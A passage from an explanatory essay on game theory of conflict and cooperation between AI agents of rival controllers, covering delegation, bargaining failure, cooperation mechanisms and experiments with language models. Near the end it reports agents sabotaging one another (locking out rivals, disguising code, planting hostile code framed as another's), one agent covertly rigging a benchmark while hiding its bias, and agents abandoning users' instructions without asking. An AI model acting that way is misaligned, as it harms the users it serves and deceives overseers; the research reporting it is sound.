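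Simulations with language models give some evidence of this problem. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In another simulation, agents governed eight countries, and all five models tested escalated to some extent, even from a neutral start. Newer models may do better.

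### When a controller wants a tougher agent

In the theorem, an agent that departs from its controller's goals can only increase the possible loss. But a controller may gain by sending an agent tougher than itself, as long as the rival can see that it is tougher. Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling recognised in 1960 that committing to a goal other than profit could be an advantage, and John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985.

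Suppose companies A and B sell the same product. Each unit costs 3 to make, and the price is 15 minus the total number of units. Each owner lets an agent decide how much to produce and tells it to maximise either profit or sales revenue. An agent that maximises revenue ignores costs, so it produces more. The table shows the profits.

| | B's agent maximises profit | B's agent maximises sales |
|---|---|---|
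| **A's agent maximises profit** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **A's agent maximises sales** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Two agents that maximise profit make 4 units each, the price is 7, and each company earns 4 × (7 − 3) = 16. If A's owner tells its agent to maximise sales instead, B's agent expects A to produce more and cuts its own output to 3. A's agent makes 6 units, the price falls to 6, and A earns 18. Each owner does better with the sales instruction whatever the other does, so both give it, and both earn 10 instead of 16.

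The advantage depends on B's agent knowing about the instruction. If A's owner gave it in secret, B's agent would go on making 4 units, A's agent would make 5.5, and A would earn only 13.75. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found more generally that owners who want profit almost never tell their managers to maximise it when each firm's managers know the incentives of the others. The instructions depart less from profit maximisation if the owners are unsure about costs when they write the contracts.

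If companies compete by setting prices, their owners prefer gentler agents, because a company that visibly keeps its price high gives its rival room to raise its price too. Sklivas (1987) found that delegation makes firms behave more like perfect competitors when they choose quantities and more like a cartel when they choose prices. A controller's choice of agent therefore depends on whether a tough agent is likely to make its rival back down or become tougher too. Military rivals can respond in either way, so we can't assume that rivalry always favours aggressive agents.

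### Chicken and the race to commit

The temptation to send a tougher agent is more dangerous when a clash destroys what both sides want. Suppose the agents of two factions claim the same orbit for their satellites, and each agent can yield or dare. The following payoffs make this a game of chicken.

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

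An agent does best to dare if the other yields and to yield if the other dares, so the two outcomes in which exactly one agent dares are Nash equilibria. In another equilibrium, each agent independently dares half the time. They then clash in a quarter of cases, and each gets an average payoff of 2.

Now suppose that A's controller sends an agent that is unable to yield, and B's agent can verify this. B's agent gets 1 by yielding and 0 by daring, so it yields and A gets 4. If A's controller had played in person, it might have backed down and got less. But B's controller can send the same kind of agent, and if both do so, everyone gets 0. The controllers are still playing chicken, but now they play it by choosing agents.

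Each faction would also like its agent to commit first. Let v be the chance that the slower of two agents sees the other's commitment in time and yields. The faster agent's faction then gets 4 and the slower one's gets 1, while a clash gives both 0. If both factions race and are equally likely to win, each expects v × (4 + 1)/2, or 2.5v. A faction that stays out of the race gets 1 if its rival commits and 3 if its rival also stays out. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, as long as v is above 0.4. If v is 0.8, both race, they clash one time in five, and each expects 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both stayed out. Making commitments easier to see makes clashes less likely between factions that are already racing, but it can also give factions a reason to race.

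Hammond and colleagues warn that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives controllers a reason to remove people from the decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. Automation is also risky when people keep the power to stop it. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

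Commitment can also make people more cooperative. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people who delegated their choices to agents cooperated more. Some were public goods games, in which everyone gains from contributions but each person would rather let others contribute. Fixing a strategy in advance seems to have kept players from reacting emotionally during the game. The review also cites work in which delegation made people more selfish and more willing to cheat. The players who cooperated more were not competing to make threats, so those results may not carry over to the game of chicken.

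### Why factions may fight when both prefer a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so both would usually prefer some deal. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might nevertheless go to war: private information, the inability to make binding promises, and stakes that nobody can divide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to a conflict between humans and AIs with goals of their own. Some of his reasoning also fits rival factions whose agents are loyal.

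Let the stakes be worth 1, let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let d be the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each expects 0.4, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The range of acceptable deals has width d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

This assumes that the two sides agree about p. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60%, A wants at least 0.56 and B wants at least 0.48. Together they want 1.04, more than there is. Writing each side's estimate of its own chances as pA and pB, no deal can satisfy both when

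(pA + pB)(1 − d) > 1

A war can also start when nobody is overconfident. Suppose A makes B a single offer on how to divide 100. B would get 50 from a war if it is strong and 30 if it is weak, and A knows only that B is weak with 70% probability. If A offers 50, B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 50. If A offers 30, a weak B accepts and A keeps 70, but a strong B fights and A gets 30, so A gets 58 on average. A rational agent therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. A strong B cannot avoid this by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

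Goldstein expects AI to make such misjudgements more likely. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there are no previous wars of this kind to learn from. AI systems are also hard to interpret and may behave unpredictably in new conditions. All of this would apply to two factions with secret models. His argument that humans and AIs analyse information differently applies less well to rival factions, since they may well use similar models. If both models make the same mistake about who would win, the factions can still reach a deal, because the inequality depends on whether their estimates are compatible.

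Agents might also be able to share secrets more safely than people. A faction that lets a rival inspect its weapons may reveal how to destroy them. A human inspector cannot forget on demand, but Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI could commit itself to erasing what it learned. If the factions could also check that the AI had kept no copy, this could considerably reduce the problem of private information.

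### When power is about to shift

Broken promises are harder to deal with. Suppose two factions, A and B, divide 100 units of resources this year and 100 next year. A has an 80% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 10% chance next year, because B is growing fast. A war now would destroy 20% of both years' resources and give the winner the rest. A therefore expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 200 = 128 from attacking now.

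If A waits, B can offer it everything this year, worth 100. But next year A would get only 8 from a war, so B has no reason to give it more than about 8. Waiting therefore gives A at most about 108, less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks. Both would prefer a binding agreement that gave A 70 each year. Over the two years, A would receive 140 and B would receive 60, compared with the 32 B expects from the war. But B cannot commit to giving A 70 next year, when B will be stronger.

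AI probably makes this problem worse. Goldstein notes that more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, that some abilities may appear suddenly, and that AI may speed up its own improvement. Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones because they leave less time to renegotiate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared such a shift, and the proposals for sabotaging a rival's AI project follow the same logic. Goldstein's argument is about AIs catching up with humanity, but the same calculation applies when one controller's agents are about to overtake another's.

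What the two sides bargain over may change the balance of power between them. Fearon's example was the Golan Heights, where whichever side held the high ground would have a military advantage in the next dispute. Similarly, a faction that gives up some of its advanced chips to settle a dispute also gives its rival the means to run more agents and demand more later. Money or access to a market might be a safer concession.

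Indivisible stakes are probably the least serious of the three problems for AI agents. Two factions cannot each have sole control of one AI system, but they can divide its income, take turns using it, or hold a lottery and compensate the loser. Agents that can compare thousands of possible deals may find a division that human negotiators would miss. But the winner might refuse to compensate the loser once it has control, so the problem with an apparently indivisible prize is often how to make promises binding.

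### Keeping a conflict limited

If fighting starts, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If the enemy holds back with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so restraint is better only when q is above one half.

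Human armies have built up that confidence partly through what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognise without discussing them. An island's shoreline is one, since crossing the water is a new step. Goldstein worries that AIs with no cities or civilians would share few such limits with humans. Rival human controllers still have cities and civilians, so this part of his argument is weaker for them. It becomes somewhat stronger if their agents fight mainly inside computer networks, because there is no obvious stopping place between copying a rival's files, slowing down its servers and disabling a power station that also supplies a hospital.

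### Clashing ideas of fairness

Agents can also fail to agree because they have too many good deals to choose from. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that neither loyalty nor great intelligence removes this problem. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe, yet they still came close to it. On this view, making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed peace.

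Suppose that plan X gives controller A 7 and controller B 3, while plan Y gives each of them 4. Without an agreement, both get 0. A's agent accepts only the plan with the largest total, X, and B's agent accepts only equal shares, so it insists on Y. Each rule is defensible, but together they leave both controllers with 0. B's agent gives up 3 by refusing X, but its developers may have trained it to reject offers it considers unfair, because rivals can offer very little to an agent that accepts anything above 0.

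The agents could try to agree on a rule for choosing between rules, but any such rule would favour one side, so they would have to bargain over it too. Their starting beliefs about each other can cause a similar problem. If one agent thinks its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, whichever is wrong may not find out until it is too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that reasonable agents might compromise through discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

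The evidence that different bargaining norms can hinder cooperation comes from people. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies of games between people from different cultures have found less cooperation than within one culture, although distrust of strangers could explain that equally well. The problem could be milder for AI agents if rival developers train them on much the same human writing. But small differences in training can produce different bargaining rules, and two agents developed separately may never have practised against each other.

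The article's most useful suggestion is that developers should deal with this early, when they have less reason to hold out for a particular bargaining rule because they don't yet know which would favour their own agents. They could agree on compatible training environments or a common bargaining module. Even then, agreement is uncertain. If one developer visibly chooses first, the other does best by adapting. If they choose at the same time, they may choose incompatible rules. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may put up with some failures in the hope that the other will give way.

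### What the models leave out

In these models, controllers choose their agents and then do not intervene. Real controllers can talk to each other, change an agent's instructions or switch it off. Intervening could stop a clash between two committed agents, but the ability to do so makes their commitments weaker. If A's owner can quietly tell its agent to stop maximising sales, B's agent has less reason to cut its output. A controller that keeps the power to intervene therefore loses some bargaining strength, and may be tempted to hide that power from its rival.

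Sourbut and colleagues assume exactly one agent per controller and one controller per agent. But the bank's loan agents in the earlier example answer to both the bank and the developer that trained them. If the bank and the developer want different things, no agent can have an individual alignment of 1 with both. A dispute between two banks may then partly become a dispute between their developers. If both banks use the same developer, that developer may be able to prevent the dispute by changing a single model.

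The bargaining model is less reassuring when power is very unequal. Goldstein sets aside cases in which one side is vastly stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing by fighting. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2% of the stakes. The factions may never fight, but A expects about 93% of the stakes from war, so any peaceful deal it accepts leaves B with at most about 7%.

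Averages can hide the same problem. In the delegation model, 6 for one car and 2 for the other counts as better than 3 each, so an outcome in which one controller takes nearly everything could count as a success. The average also leaves out third parties, such as the customers in the sales example, who paid 5 per unit instead of 7 because the two companies failed to cooperate.

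## Which arrangements make agents of rival controllers cooperate?

In the earlier game about computer break-ins, factions A and B get 3 each if both keep their promise and 1 each if both break it. If only one breaks its promise, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A controller that sent a more generous agent into this game would only expose itself to exploitation, so many researchers try to change the game instead of the agents. They call such a change a cooperation mechanism, and it is meant to let agents that care only about their own controllers reach the outcome worth 3 each.

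### Four ways to change the game

The simplest change is to have A and B play repeatedly, remember what happened, and never know which round will be the last. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, which makes five rounds on average. Each agent keeps its promises until the other breaks one, and from then on breaks its own. Keeping every promise earns an average of 5 × 3 = 15. Breaking the first one earns 5, then 1 in each of the remaining four rounds, for an average total of 9. With these payoffs, keeping promises earns at least as much as breaking them if the chance of another round is at least one half.

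Reputation works between parties that may never meet again. Each round brings a new partner, who can look up how a faction's agent treated earlier ones, as buyers check a seller's ratings. Suppose that a share q of partners check the record and break their own promise to anyone who has ever broken one. Over five rounds, a faction that always cheats gets 5 from its first partner, then 1 from each later partner who checks and 5 from each who doesn't, for an expected total of 25 − 16q. An honest faction gets 3 per round, or 15 in total, so honesty earns more only if over 62.5% of partners check. Records can also mislead, because a faction that punished a cheat by breaking a promise to it looks like a cheat itself unless the record shows whom it was dealing with.

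In mediation, a third party publishes a plan and offers to decide for two agents, A and B. If both delegate, the mediator keeps both promises. If only one delegates, the mediator protects that agent by breaking its promise. When B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by breaking its promise on its own. When B doesn't delegate, A gets the same from delegating as from breaking its promise. In both cases, A does at least as well by delegating as by breaking its promise on its own.

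A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose A and B each agree to pay the other 3 for breaking the promise.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 2, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does better by keeping the promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The contract creates no new wealth, since one side receives whatever the other pays.

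### A guarantee with a gap

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, each mechanism lets the players reach the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing course at any point, even after another player has broken the agreement. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough chance of further rounds, and the reputation result assumes a record that also covers partners' past partners.

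In the proof, everyone follows the better plan, and if anyone departs from it, all return to the old equilibrium. This threat is credible because the old outcome was already an equilibrium, so nobody gains by refusing to carry it out.

However, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium in the new game. If B will break its promise in every round whatever A does, A's best reply is to do the same. If B will reject any contract, A gains nothing by accepting one. The theorem shows that selfish agents can sustain cooperation once they expect it from each other, but it doesn't explain how they come to expect it.

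### What language models did with the four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested this on five language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which they entered twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired the models in every combination, collecting more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, the models voted, and the winning proposal took effect.

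Four of the five games were social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a public goods game, and a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns. The fifth, the stag hunt, was a baseline and doesn't count towards the scores below. A score of 0 means everyone defected, and 1 means everyone cooperated fully.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
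|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not scored |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not scored |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediation probably did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did.

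The weak results for reputation are harder to explain, since the theorem covers reputation too. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, the reverse of what a reputation system needs. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts state the new incentives openly, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's history and guess what it predicts. He adds that his versions of reputation gave the models no way to agree on what counts as a good record. The ranking therefore applies only to these designs, and the models tested are no longer the most capable.

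The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common, as they might if users switched to whichever agent did best. Over 1,000 steps, cooperation fell without a mechanism, because GPT-4o lost out to the models that exploited it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation rose to nearly 1. The simulation excludes reputation, which has no fixed match-ups to score. Cooperation changed only because poor performers disappeared, since no model learned anything. That may happen to products in a market, but it is less likely when a state or company insists on using its own model.

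Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. Under contracts, before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. The researchers observed that Claude could be too generous. A controller whose agent signs bad contracts may end up poorer even in a population that looks cooperative.

### Agents that read each other's code

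People used all four mechanisms long before AI. With software, a player can also show a rival exactly how it will decide. Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this in 2004 by letting each player submit a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. If neither player can gain by submitting a different program, the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest cooperative program. It keeps its promise if the other program's code is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise breaks it. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so both have a reason to stay with it, even in a single round. But if one copy contains an extra space, both programs break their promises.

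A sturdier program looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will keep its promise, and keeps its own only if it finds one. It cooperates with many different programs and is never cheated. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of it cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. The copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result from logic. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. "This program cooperates with its copy" is such a statement, because finding a proof of it makes the program cooperate.

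Reading code has been less reliable in practice. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing opponents' programs led to so many errors that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models are better at this analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

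That may be accurate enough to make honesty the better choice for B. Suppose A's agent keeps its promise only if it judges B's program to be honest, and it misjudges a fraction e of programs of either kind. B's expected payoff is 3(1 − e) from an honest program and 5e + (1 − e), or 1 + 4e, from a cheating one. Honesty is therefore better for B if e is below 2/7, about 29%. At an error rate of 12%, B gets 2.64 from honesty and 1.48 from cheating. But the programs in the test came from a public library and nobody had written them to fool a reader, whereas a rival with a lot at stake would try to.

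The larger difficulty is that today's agents make decisions using neural networks with billions of parameters, and nobody can prove much about these networks. A controller that showed a rival its model's weights would give away the model and reveal any weaknesses, and perhaps the controller's bargaining position. Rival controllers are therefore unlikely to open their whole systems. They could more plausibly publish a short program that governs one kind of decision, such as whether to launch a cyberattack, but each would still need evidence that the other's agents obey the program and that no other agents are operating.

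Partial disclosure can help agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled agents that learn only limited information about each other, such as that they belong to the same model family, and found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that greater transparency supported more cooperation. In a game of chicken, openness can reduce cooperation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, readable code may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

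### Making a clash less costly

Rivals who can't agree on who should win may still agree to make a clash less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) examines whether controllers can change their agents' instructions so that neither side ends up worse off, however the agents would have played.

In the earlier dispute over a satellite orbit, each controller gets 3 if both agents yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, its controller gets 4 and the other gets 1. The controllers could agree to toss a coin for the orbit, which would be worth 2.5 to each on average. But if each expects its own agent to win the orbit, for a payoff of 4, both will refuse.

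Suppose they agree instead that their agents will never damage a satellite. If both agents dare, a neutral computer bars both factions from the orbit for a year, an outcome worth 1 to each controller. The controllers also instruct their agents to treat the ban as if it were worth 0, the same as a real collision. The agents then face the same payoffs as before, so they should behave the same way. Each controller gains 1 whenever the agents would have clashed, and nothing changes otherwise. When each agent dares half the time, the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

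The instruction to fear the ban is essential. If B secretly let its agent value the ban at its true worth of 1, that agent would never lose by daring. It would get 1 whether it dared or yielded against an opponent that dares, and daring would get it 4 instead of 3 against one that yields. A's agent, if it knew this, would have to yield or accept the ban. So each controller needs some way to check the other's instructions.

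*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) has agents play a symbolic game, while their controllers commit in advance to act, and sometimes to pay each other, according to the result. This approach does not rely on what the agents privately value. In one example, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Each side's payoff from a clash rises from −9 to −2, the loser's payoff rises from 1 to 3, and the winner's stays at 5. Since the payoffs keep their order and relative spacing, the agents have no reason to play differently. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, studies promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do, including promises to give up certain actions.

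Rival controllers could accept such a scheme more easily than open code, because neither has to reveal how strong it is or concede what they are competing for. But they have to give up the option of real force, or at least accept a heavy penalty for using it. A faction that expects its threats to work mainly because they are horrifying may not want to make them milder.

### Merging into one agent

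Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more radical solution. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which means supervising staff who have interests of their own. Two AIs could merge without that second cost. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, check its design while it was under construction, and then transfer all their information and property to it. If w is the weight on A's goals, the new agent maximises

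U = wU_A + (1 − w)U_B

The merged agent has no rival to bargain with, but the original two must first bargain over w, the weight it gives to A's payoff. In the earlier example, plan X gave A 7 and B 3, while plan Y gave each of them 4. The merged agent scores X at 3 + 4w and Y at 4, so it chooses X whenever w is above one quarter. B's agent, which insisted on equal shares, would have to hold out for a w below one quarter to get them.

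Averages can also produce lopsided results. Suppose the merged agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces 2 units of value by A's standards or 1 by B's. With equal weights, it spends everything on A's goals. The parties could negotiate a minimum for B, but they would have to foresee the problem before giving up their assets.

Dai thought verifying a new AI would be much easier than verifying what an existing one is running. That may be true of a program written line by line, but developers can't currently choose the values that training produces with any reliability, so two factions that trained a joint agent might end up with one that served neither.

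Even with reliable training, human controllers have a reason to refuse a merger. Once the joint agent holds all the assets, neither side can take its share back. If either could, the merger would not have ended the rivalry. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* adds that an agent that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to different people. A controller that keeps an off switch therefore makes its agents harder to merge. Dai himself doubted that a similar process, in which minds rewrite their own goals to match, would continue until only one group remained, because such deals may need a trusted third party and the last two groups would have none.

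### Cooperation between similar agents

The earlier argument that near-copies should cooperate in the promise game can extend to agents that are merely similar. Suppose A and B both plan to keep their promises, and A considers breaking its own. If B, reasoning similarly, would also switch with probability b, A's expected payoff from switching is 5(1 − b) + b, or 5 − 4b. This is less than the 3 it gets when both keep their promises whenever b is above one half.

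Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning, because A's choice is evidence of what B will do. Causal decision theorists reply that A's choice doesn't affect B's, so A should break the promise however similar A and B are.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models that their similarity to the other player was somewhere between 0 and 100%. In the prisoner's dilemma, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation at between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. Similarity increased cooperation much less in games with more than two players.

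The researchers then told five of the models where the scores came from. Some supposedly came from tests of moral reasoning or scientific knowledge, and others from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Two agents that happened to roll the same numbers have learned nothing about each other's strategy, so the source should matter a great deal. But Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when those scores reached 100%.

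Models also overestimated how alike they were. When they read each other's answers and explanations and rated how similar they were, they gave high ratings even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. When they played with these self-assessed scores, they usually got 55–73% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. This is close to the results for repetition and mediation, though the two studies used different models.

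An agent that trusts an unfounded similarity score is easy to exploit. A controller could show a rival's agent a falsely high score and then send an agent that ignores it. Scores would be safer if an independent tester measured them on decisions like those at stake, and this testing would reveal less than publishing the agents' code. The controllers would still have to trust that the tester had examined the same agents they later faced.

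### Who would install the arrangements?

In CoopEval, the researchers enforced every contract and ran every mediator at no cost to the players. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to do this work. An online marketplace has good reason to, because buyers and sellers will leave if agents keep cheating each other. It can hold deposits or expel offenders, and courts can enforce the larger contracts. Tewolde would like designers to publish a "mechanism card" for each arrangement, stating what it requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests.

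Governments and the largest AI companies are harder to hold to an agreement. No marketplace can expel a great power, and a penalty deters it only if someone can collect. Two states could place deposits with a neutral country, but the deposits probably wouldn't be large enough to outweigh the advantage of a decisive lead in AI. Repeated interaction is the most natural arrangement between such rivals because it needs no enforcer. But it works only while each side expects the other to be able to retaliate later, and a faction that is about to pull permanently ahead has little reason to fear retaliation.

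A dominant faction might offer to run the mediator or the marketplace. Smaller factions could gain from accepting and still become dependent on the dominant one. The theorem guarantees only an outcome that everyone prefers to the existing equilibrium, which is little protection for them. That outcome may still be a very poor deal for a faction that would lose almost everything in a conflict.

### Would developers agree on a bargaining method?

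Developers could reduce the need for enforcement by building agents that already share a method of bargaining. Stefan Torges uses a toy model to examine whether they would do so in his Center on Long-Term Risk article on conflict between AI systems. For example, developer A might prefer a method that maximises the total gain, while developer B prefers one that equalises shares.

| | B uses the total-gain method | B uses the equal-shares method |
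|---|---|---|
| **A uses the total-gain method** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A uses the equal-shares method** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, but developers that choose at the same time may fail to match. In the equilibrium where each picks its own favourite 60% of the time, they match only 48% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2, less than either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite.

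When releases repeat, A can sometimes gain by holding out. If B insists on equal shares, A loses 2 in any release where it refuses to adapt. If its refusal persuades B to switch for good, A gains 1 in every later release, so holding out for one release is worthwhile if A expects more than two later releases. Developers who can't yet tell which method will favour them expect 2.5 from either one, so talking to each other may be enough for them to agree on one.

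Torges argues that such an agreement largely enforces itself, because a developer that abandons it causes a mismatch and gets 0. This is probably too optimistic if developers can break the agreement only partly. A developer might keep the common method but quietly train its agent to exaggerate its demands, much as the company owners in the earlier example gained by sending tougher agents.

Torges also considers a joint system, which would remove bargaining between AIs and be harder to back out of than a shared standard. Finding partners would be easy for either option, since the few leading developers know each other, and it is unclear which agreement would be harder to negotiate. But a joint project needs permanent management, while a shared standard needs very little. He knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects purely to solve a coordination problem. CERN and Concorde were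 joint ventures mainly because they were so expensive. He thinks a joint system is likely only if there are few leading developers, none of them is a state, and they understand how much is at stake.

All of this assumes that developers notice the problem. In case they don't, Torges suggests tournaments in which different companies' agents meet before release, or a rule that every new system must first pass tests against existing ones. The rule would make later developers adapt to whoever came first, but he warns that it might also make developers rush to release, since the first system would set the bargaining method for everyone else.

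## What do AI agents do when their instructions conflict?

Agents can start sabotaging each other even when no controller ordered or foresaw a conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by something the company had noticed in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each had their own computer, and all three could change a Python program on a fourth machine. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

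The copies acted for three factions in the sense used here, because their instructions set incompatible goals. The models in CoopEval knew the rules and payoffs of their games in advance, but these agents first had to discover that their goals conflicted.

The agents were instructed only to rewrite a program, but every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's accounts and disguised their own code so that the others would leave it alone. Some also planted hostile code that looked like another agent's work.

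### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | Every agent agreed to a settlement, for example that they would stand down |
| Unsettled | The agents had not resolved the conflict when the time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

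In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. They left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained the problem and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% is based on how the runs ended, and some had been violent earlier. In several runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that cutting off the others might harm real colleagues, but considered doing it because an endless fight would leave the system unusable. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better at getting along, since they can also take forceful action more quickly. A temporary lockout did little harm in a test but could do a lot in a hospital or power grid.

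The sabotage is probably better evidence than the truces of how rival controllers' agents would behave. Copies of one model share their training and their developer, so a peace proposal that seems reasonable to one is likely to seem reasonable to the others. In the bargaining experiments of *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), all but one of the models generally closed more deals with opponents from their own series. The conflict was also a mix-up that a single manager could have cleared up, whereas two competing companies have no common manager. But the agents attacked each other despite their shared training and without orders to compete, and agents whose controllers are rivals would have more reason to do so.

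### A peace that some users paid for

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by holding a tournament. They agreed to measure how well the program ran in each language and keep the best version. In one run, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to look as if it was choosing a metric for its own benefit. After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully, abandoning the instructions their users had given them.

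Whether those users lost out depends on what they would have had otherwise. Suppose each user values the program at 3 in the language they asked for, at 1 in another language and at 0 if sabotage leaves it broken. A fair tournament is then worth (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.7, to each user on average. Even the losers of a rigged tournament get 1, which is better than the 0 they would get from endless sabotage. But a user whose staff can't maintain a program in Rust may value the result at 0 and so gain nothing from ending the sabotage.

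The agents settled the matter without asking the users. Conceding a programming language is fairly harmless, but an agent that acts for a company or a state could also concede money, secrets or territory without asking. To prevent this, a controller could train its agents never to give up an instruction, or require them to get approval before any concession. The first option brings back the danger of endless sabotage, particularly if every controller chooses it. The second keeps the controller in charge, but the conflict may cause damage before anyone answers.

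Agents can also settle their conflicts with each other in ways that harm people other than their users, as they did in a pricing game that Anthropic ran for the same report.

### Does the stronger model get better terms?

The copies in the migration experiment were equally capable, but rival controllers may use models that differ greatly in capability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such a mismatch in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and what they might buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their users.

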